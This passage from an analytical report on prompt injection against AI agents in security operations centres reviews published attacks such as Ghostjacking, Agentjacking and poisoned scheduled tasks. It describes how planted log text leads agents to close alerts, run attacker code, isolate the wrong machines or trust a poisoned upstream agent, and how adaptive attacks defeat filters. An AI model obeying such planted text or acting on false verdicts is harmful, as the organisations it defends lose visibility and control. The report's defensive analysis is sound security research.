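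SecurityWeek's *‘Ghostjacking’ Attack Uses Poisoned Logs to Turn AI Agents Bad* reports Tenet's claim that the attack worked nine times out of ten against Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Tenet, which sells protection against this kind of attack, tested one combination of model, agent and permissions in a laboratory, and the press reports don't give the number of attempts. The agent was doing a security task, but it was a general coding agent, not a SOC product with its own checks.

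Even so, the result is striking because Claude Code was running Sonnet 4.6, the model that never issued a planted command in *LogJack*. Two differences between the tests may explain this. Shah's strictest measure counted only exact copies of the planted command, so a harmful repair that the agent devised in response to a false finding would have counted only in the broader category, where Sonnet scored 19.4%. Tenet may also have had more effective text. The company describes an experiment in which one AI session wrote attacks for another, and each refusal revealed what wording the target would accept, whereas Shah's texts were fixed in advance. A score of 0% on a fixed set of texts is poor evidence that a determined attacker will fail.

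SC Media reports that Tenet found at least 48 organisations with a potentially susceptible arrangement, six of them in the Fortune 500. Infosecurity Magazine claims that half of Fortune 500 companies are vulnerable, apparently based on the shares that use Cloudflare (42%) and Datadog, a monitoring service (48%). Those shares are much less relevant than Tenet's count, because a company using Cloudflare is vulnerable only if it also has an agent that reads the logs and can change the settings.

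Tenet also attacked agents through Datadog and through Sentry, a service that collects error reports from software. These attacks start with a key that companies leave visible in their web pages, not with a blocked request. The attacker uses the key to submit an invented error and an invented fix. When an engineer asks a coding agent to look into recent errors, the agent runs the attacker's program.

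The Sentry version added a step in which Sentry's own agent, Seer, read the false report and presented the attacker's fix as its own conclusion. The coding agent, which had the dangerous tools, then trusted Seer, and nothing marked the text as coming from an outsider. This matters for any pipeline with several agents, and Elastic's Final Review agent is exposed to a similar risk.

Some evidence for the Sentry route comes from outside the laboratory. In June, Tenet had published an earlier form of it under the name Agentjacking. SC Media's *Agentjacking attack exploits AI coding tools with fake error reports* (2026) reports that coding assistants at more than 100 companies ran Tenet's harmless test code. Infosecurity Magazine's *New “Agentjacking” Attacks Could Hijack AI Coding Agents* gives a success rate of 85% across the most popular agents. These are again Tenet's own figures, and they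 concern programmers' tools, but they show that real organisations had connected agents to data that strangers could write and had let those agents run programs.

Tenet informed all three platforms in June. Sentry added a content filter, but the researchers say that no single bug causes the problem and that the platforms accept they can't fix it on their side. That seems right for the Cloudflare case at least, because a firewall log that left out the attacker's words would be less useful to analysts who need to know what the attacker tried.

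### Agents that isolate the wrong machine

A SOC's response agents spend much of their time on containment, which means cutting off whatever the attacker is using. *OpenSec* (Barnes, 2026) tests how an agent does this in a simulated break-in. The attacker sends a phishing email, uses the stolen password, moves to other machines, reaches the company's data and tries to take it out. A language model plays the attacker within fixed rules. The defending agent reads logs, alerts and emails, and can isolate a machine, block a domain or reset a user's account. The agent has 15 steps, and the attack continues until the agent contains it.

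Each of four models went through 40 such episodes, all with planted text somewhere in the evidence.

| Model | Episodes with any containment | Episodes with at least one wrong containment | Average step of the first containment | Acted on a detail from planted text that fitted the incident |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 100% | 82.5% | 4.1 | 25% |
| DeepSeek 3.2 | 92.5% | 65% | 9.0 | 15% |
| Gemini 3 | 75% | 57.5% | 8.6 | 15% |
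| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 62.5% | 45% | 10.6 | 20% |

Whenever the models acted, they identified the real threat, but they also took a little over four wrong containment actions for every ten correct ones. Depending on the model, only 37.5% to 54.2% of containment actions came after the agent had retrieved trustworthy evidence about the target. Barnes describes the models' weakness as a lack of restraint, since they had no trouble detecting threats.

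Planted text may not have caused all these mistakes. Every episode contained some, so there are no episodes without it for comparison, and the models might have isolated the wrong machines anyway. The prompt may also have encouraged them, because it listed each containment tool with an example of its use. The last column of the table is a closer measure of the attacker's influence. It counts cases in which the agent used a tool on a target, such as a domain or a machine, that was named only in the planted text.

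That measure can also miss wrong containments. If planted text cast suspicion on the company's real payment server, and the server's name also appeared in ordinary logs, the agent could isolate the server without the test counting it. An attacker who wanted an outage would probably choose a real server. Planted text may therefore have caused more wrong containments than the last column shows, but finding out how many more would require running the same episodes without the text.

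As in the other studies, crude commands worked poorly. They led to violations in 0% to 7% of cases, and long or multilingual texts did so in 0% to 10%. Text that fitted the incident led to violations in 15% to 25% of cases.

Barnes argues that resisting injections and exercising restraint are unrelated, and Sonnet 4.5's results give this some support. The model waited longest before acting and made the fewest wrong containments, but it still acted on well-fitted planted text in 20% of cases, more than Gemini 3 or DeepSeek 3.2. With only 40 episodes per model, the gap between 15% and 20% is too small to rank them. But an agent that investigates for longer also reads more of the attacker's text, and if it doesn't check the claims there against trusted records, the extra steps may give the planted text more chances to work.

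## What an attacker gains, and what limits the gain

An attacker who blinds a SOC's agent mainly gains time. In the shop example, the intruder can keep copying customer records after the agent closes the alert, and use the same access to look for passwords and reach other machines. Pandey and Bhujang point out that a wrong label or summary can delay containment even if the model has no tools. An attacker may also gain time without a wrong verdict, by steering the agent into an action that needs human approval and exploiting the wait. ITmedia's *マルウェアに「核兵器の作り方を教えて」 AIによるコード解析を止めさせる新手口「GuardBreaker」* (2026), a Japanese summary of ESET's research, mentions this possibility.

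A wrong verdict also leaves a misleading record. The agent writes down why it judged the activity harmless, and its explanation may end up in tickets and dashboards. Emerging Evaluations Project warns that the explanation can influence both people and other software there. An investigator who looks into the break-in months later may start from a false address, or skip the alert because someone seems to have examined it already.

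*The Dark Side of Autonomy* (Nakajima, 2026) demonstrates several of these gains in a laboratory. Nakajima, who handles incidents at the Japanese company NTT DATA, connected an agent to Velociraptor, a tool that collects evidence from many computers. The attacker already controlled a Windows machine and could create a scheduled task, which makes Windows start a program at set times. Text in the task's settings led the agent to report that it had found no threat. Different text led it to report the Edge browser's ordinary updater as a threat and invent reasons, which would send analysts after a harmless program. Nakajima also got the agent to run an attacker's program with Velociraptor's high privileges and to spread the intrusion to a Linux machine.

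An attacker may also learn which model the defender uses. If a text affects only one company's models, as Anthropic's test string did, an attacker who sees it work can identify the provider. Outsiders can rarely see this directly, but an agent reveals itself if it contacts an address in the planted text. An attacker who knows the model can practise on it beforehand, though this may not always help. Repeated attempts at a cover story helped against the smaller of the two Gemini models but not the larger.

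Attackers already test their attacks against conventional security products before using them. Sophos' *AI Security Report 2026* (2026) describes an operation in which about a dozen AI agents wrote malware and tested it against three named endpoint products, producing more than 70 evasion techniques. The operator later used the results to deploy ransomware and steal data.

### What the attack depends on

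The planted text has to survive collection and parsing, when software may shorten a field, drop it or encode its characters. Seymour set out to catalogue which attacker-controlled fields survive ingestion into a production SIEM, and to test which of them reach and steer an agent. Such results would remove much of the uncertainty about this attack, but the published abstract doesn't name the fields or give success rates.

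An agent then has to read the planted text. *Parser-Free Querying of Security Logs* (2026) describes Sieve, a tool that shows a language model only a sample of log lines. The model writes a search program based on the sample, and ordinary code runs that program over the whole log. A planted line outside the sample never reaches the model. But Karanjai and colleagues call the attack "passive" because the text stays in storage until an analyst asks a model about the logs. The attacker can't choose when that happens, but may get several chances while the SIEM keeps the entry.

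The attack also depends on the agent's verdict being decisive. Only a minority of teams in the Strike48 poll gave their agents that much autonomy, but the share may be growing. Help Net Security's *I underestimated how fast security teams would trust AI to act* (2026), an article that promotes the vendor Exaforce, describes teams that at first approve every recommendation themselves, then let the system act alone on the most time-consuming alerts once it has been accurate on them for a while. But a good record on ordinary alerts is weak evidence of how an agent handles planted text. In PCQuest's *Agentic AI in cybersecurity*, Aaron Bugal of Sophos singles out the first 90 to 180 days as the time to review an agent's decisions, so an attacker who arrives later may face fewer checks.

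Finally, the attack succeeds only if no other detection prompts an effective response. Most published success rates measure only how the model responds to text that has already reached it. Pandey and Bhujang, for instance, put every planted text straight into the prompt. If only half of such texts reached the agent in a real pipeline, their 68% success rate would fall to 34%, and the later conditions could lower it further.

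### One alert and many

The SOC usually has more than one chance to notice an intrusion. As an illustration, suppose an intrusion raises *n* alerts, and planted text suppresses each with probability *s*, independently of the others. The probability that the text suppresses all of them is sⁿ. With *s* = 0.68, the rate for false claims of authority in Pandey and Bhujang's labelling test, this is 68% for one alert, about 15% for five and 2% for ten.

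Under the same assumptions, the attacker would suppress an average of s/(1 − s) alerts, or about two, before one got through. If the intrusion raised one alert a day, that would give the attacker about two days. That is enough time to steal a customer database but may be too little for a slow espionage campaign.

Realistic values of *n* are uncertain. TechRadar's *The most dangerous attacker of the past year looked completely ordinary* reports on Anthropic's study of 832 accounts the company had banned for malicious cyber activity. The least capable users averaged about 16 distinct attack techniques, and the most capable about 20. If each of 16 techniques raised one alert, the chance of suppressing them all would be 0.2%. But some techniques raise no alert, others raise several, and attackers carry out some techniques outside the victim's network.

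Pandey and Bhujang's rate may also be too high for the text that attackers currently use. Fetterman (2026), in *Ignore all instructions and read this blog*, examined 84 malware samples from January 2025 to July 2026 that contained text aimed at AI analysis. The best techniques steered the result in the attacker's favour in about 35% of test runs. With *s* = 0.35, an attacker would have a 0.5% chance of suppressing five independent alerts. However, the samples were files, so the rate may differ for log entries.

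The probabilities are this small only if the outcomes for different alerts are independent, and often they aren't. If the attacker puts the same string in every alert, the same model reads it each time under the same instructions, so a model that accepts the string once will probably accept it again. In the extreme case, all the alerts share one outcome, and suppressing ten is as likely as suppressing one.

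| Number of alerts | Independent, *s* = 0.68 | 68% for the first, then 95% for each one after a success | All alerts share one outcome | Text that always halts the model, in a pipeline that fails open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 68% | 68% | 68% | 100% |
| 5 | 15% | 55% | 68% | 100% |
| 10 | 2% | 43% | 68% | 100% |

The 95% is an assumed figure for partial dependence between alerts, which could arise from reused context, for example. If a wrong closure enters the case history that a workflow like Elastic's adds to new alerts, the agent may treat it as a precedent, even when the next request contains no planted text. According to Infosecurity Magazine, Tenet's researchers also found that attackers could leave backdoors in an agent's configuration and memory, which could affect later investigations.

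The 68% mainly describes the share of different log entries on which the text worked, not the chance that a given attempt succeeds. This is because Pandey and Bhujang ran the model at temperature 0, a setting that makes it choose the most probable next token and usually give the same answer to the same input. An intruder who keeps producing entries of a susceptible kind could therefore have a much better chance than sⁿ, while one who produces resistant entries could fail every time.

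Nakajima's measurements show that an average success rate can mislead. He tried to hide a malicious scheduled task from four models, using four versions of the analyst's prompt and 50 trials for each combination of model and prompt. With Qwen3-235B, a large open model, the attack worked in 100%, 100% and 98% of trials under the three looser prompts, but never when the prompt demanded a strict output format.

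Suppose four SOCs each used that model with a different one of the prompts. The average success rate for a single alert would be 74.5%, and raising that to the tenth power would give about a 5% chance of suppressing ten alerts. The actual chance, averaged across the four SOCs, would be about 70%, because the SOC with the strict prompt would catch the first alert, two others would miss all ten, and the last would miss all ten about 82% of the time. A success rate averaged across different SOCs therefore can't be used as *s* for an intrusion into one of them.

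If a string always halts the model and the pipeline fails open, *s* is 1, so *sⁿ* is also 1 for any number of alerts. Extra detection rules don't help if all their alerts go to the same agent. If the pipeline fails closed, the same string suppresses no alerts. Anthropic's test string, since patched, came closest to always halting a model.

Repeating an instruction can also hurt the attacker. In Emerging Evaluations Project's test with ten logs, several copies worked much less often than one. A model that processes many alerts together may detect that the same odd phrase appears in all of them, so the attacker's chance of success could fall below sⁿ.

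### Detection that doesn't need the agent

One reason to doubt the danger is that conventional detection still works, as it did against Hades in the analysis Schneier quotes. Juraj Janosik of ESET says in Help Net Security's *Russian hackers plant nuclear weapon prompt in malware* (2026) that some conventional layers of detection may be cheaper and more reliable than complex AI models. Sophos notes that intruders also still have to move between machines and send stolen data out through channels defenders can observe.

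These points are correct, but a detection rule protects the organisation only if its result reaches a person or blocks something without the agent. In a pipeline like Elastic's, the rule that finds the SQL injection sends its alert to the agent that reads the planted text. Adding rules to such a pipeline would increase *n* without making the outcomes independent. By contrast, a firewall that blocks the request stops that attempt whatever the agent concludes, and an endpoint product can kill malware without waiting for triage.

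Conventional detection therefore reduces the risk more in some SOCs than in others. If a team uses an agent only to write summaries and still sends every severe alert to an analyst, a wrong summary does little harm as long as the analyst looks at the alert. But when a team has adopted agents because nobody had time for the alerts, an alert that the agent dismisses may never reach a person.

### Planted text as evidence

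The attacker's text can also reveal the attack. Fetterman argues that this text must be plaintext and is therefore always detectable. His samples partly support this. Over 15 months, at least four actors copied the comment from FRUITSHELL, the first known malware of this type, word for word into nine other scripts, so a simple search for that comment would find them all.

But someone has to run that search. Splunk, a SIEM vendor, publishes a detection rule for prompt injection through the Model Context Protocol, a common way of connecting models to tools, but ships it switched off. That may be reasonable, since customers often need to tune a rule before using it. Once enabled, the rule runs hourly on records between 10 and 70 minutes old, so an agent that closes alerts within a minute will usually have closed the alert before the rule checks the record. If the rule's findings go to that agent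 for triage, the agent may read the planted text again and dismiss the warning as well.

*Parser-Free Querying of Security Logs* similarly defends its tool by arguing that an analyst could also read any line an attacker writes to influence the model. This argument is stronger for a tool that an analyst uses during an investigation than for one that closes alerts unattended, since few analysts read the logs behind a closed alert.

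Cover stories weaken the argument further. They are plaintext too, but a search for suspicious instructions would miss them.

Because the injected text is stored, a company that learns of one successful injection can search its older records for the same wording and reopen the affected cases. This shortens the attacker's time in the network, though it can't undo a theft that has already happened.

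### Human analysts miss alerts too

In a SOC without agents, analysts never reach many of the alerts, and when tired they misjudge some that they do read. A fair comparison would give analysts and agents the same alerts, with and without planted text, at a realistic workload, and count the attacks each missed. It would also need a group of analysts who see the agent's verdicts, because many SOCs work that way.

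Whether an agent misses fewer attacks than analysts do depends on how many attacks contain planted text and how often that text works. A rough calculation assumes that analysts miss 28% of attacks, the share of alerts left uninvestigated in Prophet Security's survey, and judge the rest correctly. It also assumes that an agent reads everything, missing 10% of ordinary attacks and 68% of those with planted text. The agent would then miss fewer attacks overall if less than about 31% of them contained such text. If planted text raised its miss rate only to 35%, the threshold would be 72%. The 10% is an assumption, and the 28% covers all alerts, whereas analysts probably skip fewer of the alerts that come from real attacks.

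The calculation also treats all missed attacks alike. An attacker who relies on a backlog needs some luck, but one who finds text that works can reuse it in every later attack on the same agent. An uninvestigated alert also normally stays open or unread, while a wrongly closed one looks finished. D3 Security's *100 Wrong Verdicts a Day* argues that human analysts kept a running tally of what they hadn't checked, and that a wrong automatic closure can stay invisible until a breach review. D3 sells a competing AI product and gives no data for this, and analysts also close alerts wrongly. Still, someone can go back to a visible backlog, which is a real advantage.

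### No confirmed case

As of October 2026, no public report appears to confirm that a production SOC missed an intrusion because planted text misled or stopped its agent, though several come close.

The nearest case comes from the security company Mandiant, which in March 2026 responded to attacks that the group UNC6780, also known as TeamPCP, spread through compromised software suppliers. According to Help Net Security's *One runaway AI agent racked up a $50,000 cloud bill* (2026), the group used prompt injection, among other techniques, against coding assistants and security scanners that use language models. The article doesn't report whether this caused any scanner to miss the malware.

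In another case, the security company SentinelOne found 38 fake system messages in a Mac backdoor that it links to North Korea. Infosecurity Magazine's *macOS Backdoor Uses Prompt Injection to Evade AI Triage* says the messages described invented memory errors, expired credentials and other faults, apparently to make an AI tool abandon its analysis. The messages are good evidence of what the attackers wanted, but they don't show that the attack worked. The same is true of GuardBreaker, since BugsToday's *Russian Malware Is Trying to Attack Your AI Security Analyst* (2026) notes that public reporting names no model or product that it bypassed. The Ghostjacking attacks succeeded, but PointGuard AI's *GhostJacking Turns Trusted Security Alerts Into Agent Commands* describes all of them as controlled laboratory tests.

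The lack of a confirmed case may mean that such failures are rare, or that victims don't recognise them. To confirm a case, an investigator would have to show that the agent would have reached a different verdict without the planted text, and many SOCs may not keep the records needed to do this. A victim that established the cause would also have little reason to publish it.

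## Filtering and marking untrusted text before the model reads it

Planted text can only sway an agent if the model reads it, so most proposed defences change or remove outsiders' words on their way to the model. Another approach limits what the model may answer. Suppose the user agent in the online shop example contains a false message in which a SOC administrator approves the request. The common measures would treat it as follows:

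| Measure | What happens to the false message | Why it should help |
|---|---|---|
| Labelling fields | Code puts it between tags that name the field, and the prompt states that field values are untrusted data | The model can tell the SOC's words from an outsider's |
| Removing suspicious phrases | Code replaces wording typical of injections with a neutral marker | The model never reads the instruction |
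| Replacing free text with structured values | Code passes on a placeholder, or facts about the text such as its length | No sentence written by an outsider reaches the model |
| Classifying | A separate model scores the text for signs of injection, and the pipeline blocks or flags it | A model trained for this one job may recognise what the triage model would obey |
| Restricting the output | The message stays, but code accepts only answers from a fixed list | The attacker can't make the agent write a misleading story or an unexpected command |

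Labelling leaves the attacker's text in the input and relies on the model having been trained to discount it. Phrase removal and classifiers work only if they detect the attack. Restricting the output to a fixed list still lets an attacker steer a triage agent towards "benign", because the list has to include that answer. Replacement is the only one of these methods that works without judging whether the text is malicious, but it protects only the fields it covers.

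### Four versions of one prompt

Pandey and Bhujang gave GPT-4o-mini the same planted texts under four versions of the prompt. With no defence, the attacks had an average success rate of 26.6% across all tasks and classes of text. Labelling the fields reduced this to 17.3%. Adding a keyword filter to the labels reduced it to 13.2%, and adding a restriction on the output instead reduced it to 11.8%. No version combined all three measures, so the test doesn't show what they would achieve together.

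These averages flatter the defences. Half of the planted texts were direct overrides or obfuscated payloads, which seldom worked even without a defence. An attacker who chose the best class of text for each task would do much better:

| Defence | Average success | Best text against labels | Best text against summaries | Best text against recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 26.6% | 68% | 96% | 39% |
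| Labelled fields | 17.3% | 17% | 75% | 37% |
| Labelled fields and keyword filter | 13.2% | 22% | 35% | 21% |
| Labelled fields and restricted output | 11.8% | 33% | 38% | 20% |

Labelling the fields protected the model's one-word verdicts well but did little for summaries and recommendations. Restricting the output as well as labelling the fields gave the lowest average suppression rate of the three defences, but it protected verdicts least because of injected texts that falsely claimed authority. These texts suppressed 68% of verdicts without a defence, 15% with labelled fields, 22% with the keyword filter and 33% with labels and restricted output. Out of 120 malicious entries, about 18 passed as benign with labels alone and about 40 with both measures.

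Pandey and Bhujang explain that the restriction takes effect only after the model has read the false claim. When the model then has to choose from a short list, its deference to the supposed administrator leads it to answer "benign" more often. This explains why restricted output did worse than the keyword filter, which removes some of the claims before the model reads them. It explains the gap between 15% and 33% less convincingly, because the model read the false claim in both versions. The paper also calls the choice binary, although the list had three labels.

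A model that answers in its own words can express doubt. It might write that the request resembles SQL injection but that an administrator seems to have approved it, and a scorer would probably not count that as a benign verdict. If the model had to choose from a fixed list, the same doubt could lead it to answer "benign". Nobody has tested this explanation, but it suggests that a restricted format should at least include an answer such as "unknown", as Elastic's does.

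The success rate of direct overrides in summaries rose from 5% with labelled fields to 15% when the keyword filter was added. The difference is barely larger than the statistical uncertainty, but a plausible cause is that the filter deletes the familiar phrase that gives the attack away and leaves the rest of the instruction in place.

### Why classifiers miss instructions inside logs

Shah ran the records from *LogJack* through commercial and open-source injection detectors, and Pasquini and colleagues did the same with their false diagnoses of software errors. The detectors missed nearly everything in both studies.

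| Detector | Caught in Shah's test | Caught by Pasquini and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's Azure Prompt Shields | 1 of 32 | 0% |
| Google's Model Armor | 0 of 32 | Not tested |
| ProtectAI's open-source classifier | 1 of 32, plus one harmless record | Not tested |
| Meta's Prompt Guard 2 | Not tested | 0% |
| DataSentinel, an academic detector | Not tested | 15% |

In Shah's test, Microsoft's filter caught only one text, which contained a blatant override phrase. Amazon's equivalent product doesn't inspect the results of an agent's tool calls, so it never scanned the logs.

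The Microsoft and Google filters detected the same texts when Shah presented them without the surrounding log. Shah gives no figures for this comparison, but attributes the difference to "contextual camouflage". Developers train these classifiers mainly on direct attacks, such as a demand that a chatbot disregard its instructions. In a log, the planted command appears among timestamps, severity levels, service names and error traces. Real error reports often include instructions for fixing the error, so the command looks like ordinary documentation without the attacker having to encode or hide anything.

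Detectors could also miss a short command because it makes up only a small part of a long record. But Pasquini and colleagues had each detector examine the telemetry one line at a time, and two of the three still caught nothing. The injected false diagnoses fitted the agent's task, so a detector that looks for out-of-place instructions would have little to find.

None of the detectors in that study raised a false alarm. They might in a SOC, because its logs contain real attack code and quoted phishing emails, which a classifier could mistake for injections.

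Scanning entries one by one also leaves a SOC open to context stitching, in which an attacker splits an instruction across several entries. A filter that scans all the entries together would have access to every fragment, but it would have to find them among a lot of ordinary log text.

Shah told Google that Model Armor had failed. Google replied that bypasses of its AI safety filters are out of scope for its reward programme, "regardless of how serious, creative, or easy the exploit is". This is reasonable if the filter is one of several layers, but it also means that customers shouldn't rely on such a filter as a security boundary.

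Karanjai and colleagues combined input filtering, prompt hardening and output validation. They report a 90.4% reduction in successful attacks, with 8.4% of attacks still succeeding. Without defences, the success rate was 83.4% on average across three models and 88.2% at its highest. The reduction was probably measured from the higher figure, because cutting 88.2% by 90.4% leaves 8.5%, which is closer to the reported 8.4% than the 8.0% left by cutting 83.4% by as much.

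How much protection this gives depends on the attacker's goal. If each attempt has an independent 8.4% chance of success, an intruder who has to suppress ten alerts will almost certainly fail. But an attacker who wants an agent to misuse a tool needs only one success, and has a 58% chance of getting at least one in ten attempts.

### Replacing outsiders' words with placeholders

AIOpsShield, a defence by Pasquini and colleagues, replaces the parts of a log that an outsider wrote, without trying to recognise attacks. Code can find those parts because software writes most of its logs from fixed templates. A message about a failed login, for example, has the same words around the username every time. The tool works in two stages.

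Before the agent goes into service, the tool explores the organisation's application and sends it malformed requests, much as an attacker would, but with a harmless unique marker in every input. It then searches the telemetry for the marker, including differently encoded variants. Any entry that contains the marker has a field that outsiders can write to. For loosely structured entries, a language model writes a search pattern that picks out the field, and code tests the pattern on several examples. An attacker can't influence this step because the tool uses only its own test data. The three demonstration applications needed 12, 84 and 132 templates.

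Once the agent is running, the tool intercepts all telemetry before the agent reads it. When an entry matches a template, the tool replaces the outsider's text with a numbered label, such as "Username 12". The same text always gets the same label, so the agent can still notice that the same user-agent string appears in many requests. The original logs remain unchanged for human analysts.

When the researchers repeated their attacks, which had succeeded in 90% of trials, none worked. This result is stronger than a classifier's score on a fixed set of texts, because an attacker gains nothing by rewording text that never reaches the model. The attacker would have to find a field that the setup missed or a message too irregular for any template. Pasquini and colleagues argue that the defender has the advantage in this search because the defender can read the application's source code. Many SOCs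 lack that advantage, since they collect telemetry from dozens of commercial products whose code they can't read, and an update to any of them may change the format of its logs.

The researchers also checked whether the agent could still do its job with no attacker present, running it three times on each of 12 tasks involving software faults. It completed 18 of 36 runs without the tool and 17 of 36 with it. The test is small, but it gives no sign of a serious loss in performance. However, the faults, such as a wrong port number or an unregistered database user, had nothing to do with what visitors had typed.

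In a SOC, what visitors typed is often the evidence. If a filter replaced every field that outsiders can write, the agent in the shop example would see the sender's address, the time, the status code, the size of the reply and a placeholder for the URL. It could infer from the detection rule's name that the URL contained characters typical of SQL, and the unusually large reply would still be a clue. But it couldn't distinguish an attack from a customer's search for a name with an apostrophe, which is the kind of false positive that a triage agent is supposed to close.

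Other alerts would be harder to investigate this way. DNS tunnelling hides stolen data in the domain names being looked up, so an agent that sees only placeholders would have to rely on the number and timing of the lookups. If the command line were hidden, an alert would show that a program ran but not what instructions it was given.

Ordinary code can recover part of this. Before replacing the text, it can check whether an attempted username belongs to an employee, how long and how random a DNS name is, or whether a domain is on a list of known malicious ones. It then passes only those results to the model, as numbers or yes-or-no values, which cannot contain a sentence. But someone has to decide in advance which facts will matter, and SOCs use language models partly to deal with evidence nobody anticipated.

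### Evidence that a defence makes the model skip

A defence can also lose evidence even when the text stays in the prompt, because the model may learn to ignore anything that resembles an instruction. A model that does this would still pass most prompt injection tests. *The Hidden Cost of Prompt Injection Defense* (University of Illinois, 2026) describes SecFid, a benchmark that distinguishes models that treat planted text as data from models that ignore it.

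In one example, the model has to list every university mentioned in a document, and the planted text asks which state Stanford University is in. The model should treat the question as data and add Stanford to its list. A model that obeys the question will answer "California" instead, and one that skips it will leave Stanford out. The benchmark has 1,168 such examples, and none of the 48 configurations tested scored high on both resisting instructions and preserving the text.

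| Configuration | Didn't obey the planted text | Preserved its content |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B, no added defence | 47.8% | 96.5% |
| The same model with SecAlign | 99.3% | 71.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B with Defensive Tokens | 98.1% | 46.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 74.0% | 83.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 85.2% | 67.7% |

The tasks were translation, editing, extraction and counting, so the figures don't carry over directly to logs. But the same behaviour could do serious damage in a SOC. If an attacker puts an instruction in the same field as evidence of the attack and the model skips the whole field, its summary will omit the attack even though the model didn't follow the instruction.

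Further training can reduce the trade-off. When the researchers trained a model with SecAlign further on their own benchmark, the share of content it preserved in editing tasks rose from 46.5% to 83.2%, while its resistance stayed above 99%. They had left editing tasks out of the training, so the model hadn't simply learned them.

### A filter for each kind of SOC task

*StateFence* (Dai and Guerra-Manzanares, 2026) filters security evidence according to the task, because a suspicious string may be useless in a summary but essential when the task is to extract indicators of compromise, the addresses, domains and file names that other defenders can use to recognise an attack. For summaries, it removes instruction-like text and passes on the remaining facts with their sources. For extraction, it first copies possible indicators from the original evidence into a separate list, so that the filter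 can't delete them.

For triage, StateFence also checks the severity after the model answers. If the evidence matches a rule for misuse of a privileged account, code sets the severity to "critical", whatever the model wrote. Another rule sets it to "high" for certain signs of a compromised computer, such as an encoded command on a machine in the finance department.

Dai and Guerra-Manzanares tested each of four models on 64 triage cases that contained planted text. The table gives the share of cases in which the final severity was wrong.

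| Model | No defence | Best of three published defences | StateFence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 53.1% | 37.5% | 12.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 34.4% | 20.3% | 10.9% |
| Grok 4 Fast | 56.3% | 39.1% | 9.4% |
| Qwen3-32B | 26.6% | 31.3% | 4.7% |

Many of these errors had nothing to do with the planted text. Counting only the cases that a model got right on clean evidence and wrong after the injection gives error rates of 19–25% without a defence and 2–6% with StateFence. That is still a large improvement, and these models are much newer than GPT-4o-mini.

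However, much of the improvement probably comes from the severity rules, which the researchers wrote by hand and acknowledge apply only within the scenarios they evaluated. The encoded command on a finance computer is also the paper's own example of an attack. An intrusion that matched no rule would keep whatever severity the model gave it. Still, on less tidy evidence from four public sources, the system, using GPT-5.4, got only 8.6% of attacked cases wrong.

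The extraction results give weaker support to the idea that each task needs its own filter. Three of the four models extracted the indicators successfully more often with the best published defence than with StateFence. DataFilter, a general filter, also recovered the largest share of indicators from the public evidence. General filters can delete evidence, but a good one may rarely do so.

### Attackers who adjust to the defence

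Most of these results come from texts that the researchers chose before they switched the defence on. A real attacker can study a defence and change the text until the attack works. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, did this to 12 published defences against prompt injection and jailbreaks (attempts by a user to get forbidden answers). Their programs write a text, try it on the defended model, score the result and use the best attempts to write new ones. The attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences. The original papers had reported success rates near zero for most of the 12.

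One of the 12 was Spotlighting, which uses special markers to separate trusted from untrusted text, much like labelled log fields. Standard attacks succeeded against it as little as 1% of the time, but the adaptive search succeeded more than 95% of the time. In a competition, over 500 participants found 265 texts that defeated it. SecAlign, which resisted instructions so well in SecFid, was also among the 12.

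One defence repeats the user's request after the untrusted text. An injected text got past it by describing the attacker's task as a step the agent had to complete before carrying out that request. This worked because the text didn't include an instruction to abandon the request.

Nasr and colleagues gave their attackers ample computing power and many attempts because they wanted to know whether a defence could hold, not how much effort it would take to break. An outsider attacking a SOC has fewer advantages, but can subscribe to a commercial filter or download an open one and privately test texts on it until one passes.

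In *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response*, the adaptive attacker had only limited feedback, but its cover stories worked even though the prompt marked every field as untrusted. The residual rates of 11.8% and 8.4% from the fixed tests are therefore better read as a lower bound on what a determined attacker could achieve than as an estimate of the remaining risk.

### The comparison with SQL injection

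In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C argued in December 2025 that it is dangerous to hope prompt injection can be solved the way programmers largely solved SQL injection. He is a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), which advises British organisations on computer security.

Parameterised queries prevent SQL injection because databases already distinguish instructions from data. Language models don't, and detecting injections, training models to prefer the operator's instructions and marking untrusted text are all attempts to add that distinction afterwards. David C thinks it is very possible that nobody will ever fully prevent prompt injection.

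He compares a language model to a "confused deputy", a privileged program that someone with fewer privileges tricks into acting for them. Developers can repair an ordinary confused deputy, but he calls language models "inherently confusable". He supports marking data because it makes attacks harder. He is more sceptical of blocking known phrases, since an attacker can reword an instruction in endless ways, and he warns against products that claim to stop prompt injection completely. He says developers should put most of their effort into ordinary code that limits what the system can do after the model has been fooled. If an organisation can't tolerate the remaining risk, he suggests that the task may not suit a language model.

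The test results support him on phrases, markers and classifiers. AIOpsShield is a partial exception, because in the fields it covers, no wording can reach the model. But AIOpsShield does this by withholding the visitor's text, whereas a parameterised query lets the database use it safely. Withholding it is acceptable when the agent is looking for a wrong port number, but much less so when the agent has to decide whether a URL contains an attack.

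An agent that perfectly separated instructions from data would never obey a log entry, but it could still believe a cover story, such as an entry that describes an intruder's command as an urgent repair.

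## Building the pipeline so that a missing verdict raises an alarm

Filtering can't stop every planted text or cover story, so a SOC also needs measures that work after its model has stopped or reached the wrong verdict. Most leave the decision to ordinary code or a person. None covers all four of Seymour's effects, and few have been tested against planted text in published work.

| Measure | What it catches | What it misses | Evidence |
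|---|---|---|---|
| Holding every alert without a valid verdict | Denial of analysis | A complete but wrong verdict | Recommended, and largely in use at Elastic |
| Matching alerts with outcomes | Alerts lost after the SIEM raised them | Wrong verdicts, and events the SIEM never stored | Reasoning only |
| Alarm on spikes in refusals | Repeated denial of analysis | A single refusal | Recommended |
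| Test attacks | Outages, and weakness to known planted texts | Text that affects only the attacker's own alerts | Reasoning only |
| Rules with their own path to a person | Suppression and denial, if a rule recognises the attack | Attacks that no such rule recognises | Recommended |
| Checkable evidence for a benign verdict | Unsupported closures and invented tickets | Stories that match genuine records | Measured on ordinary errors, not planted text |
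| Checks on the agent's actions | Attacker-directed tool calls | Wrong verdicts, unless closing an alert counts as an action | One small synthetic test |

### Holding the alert

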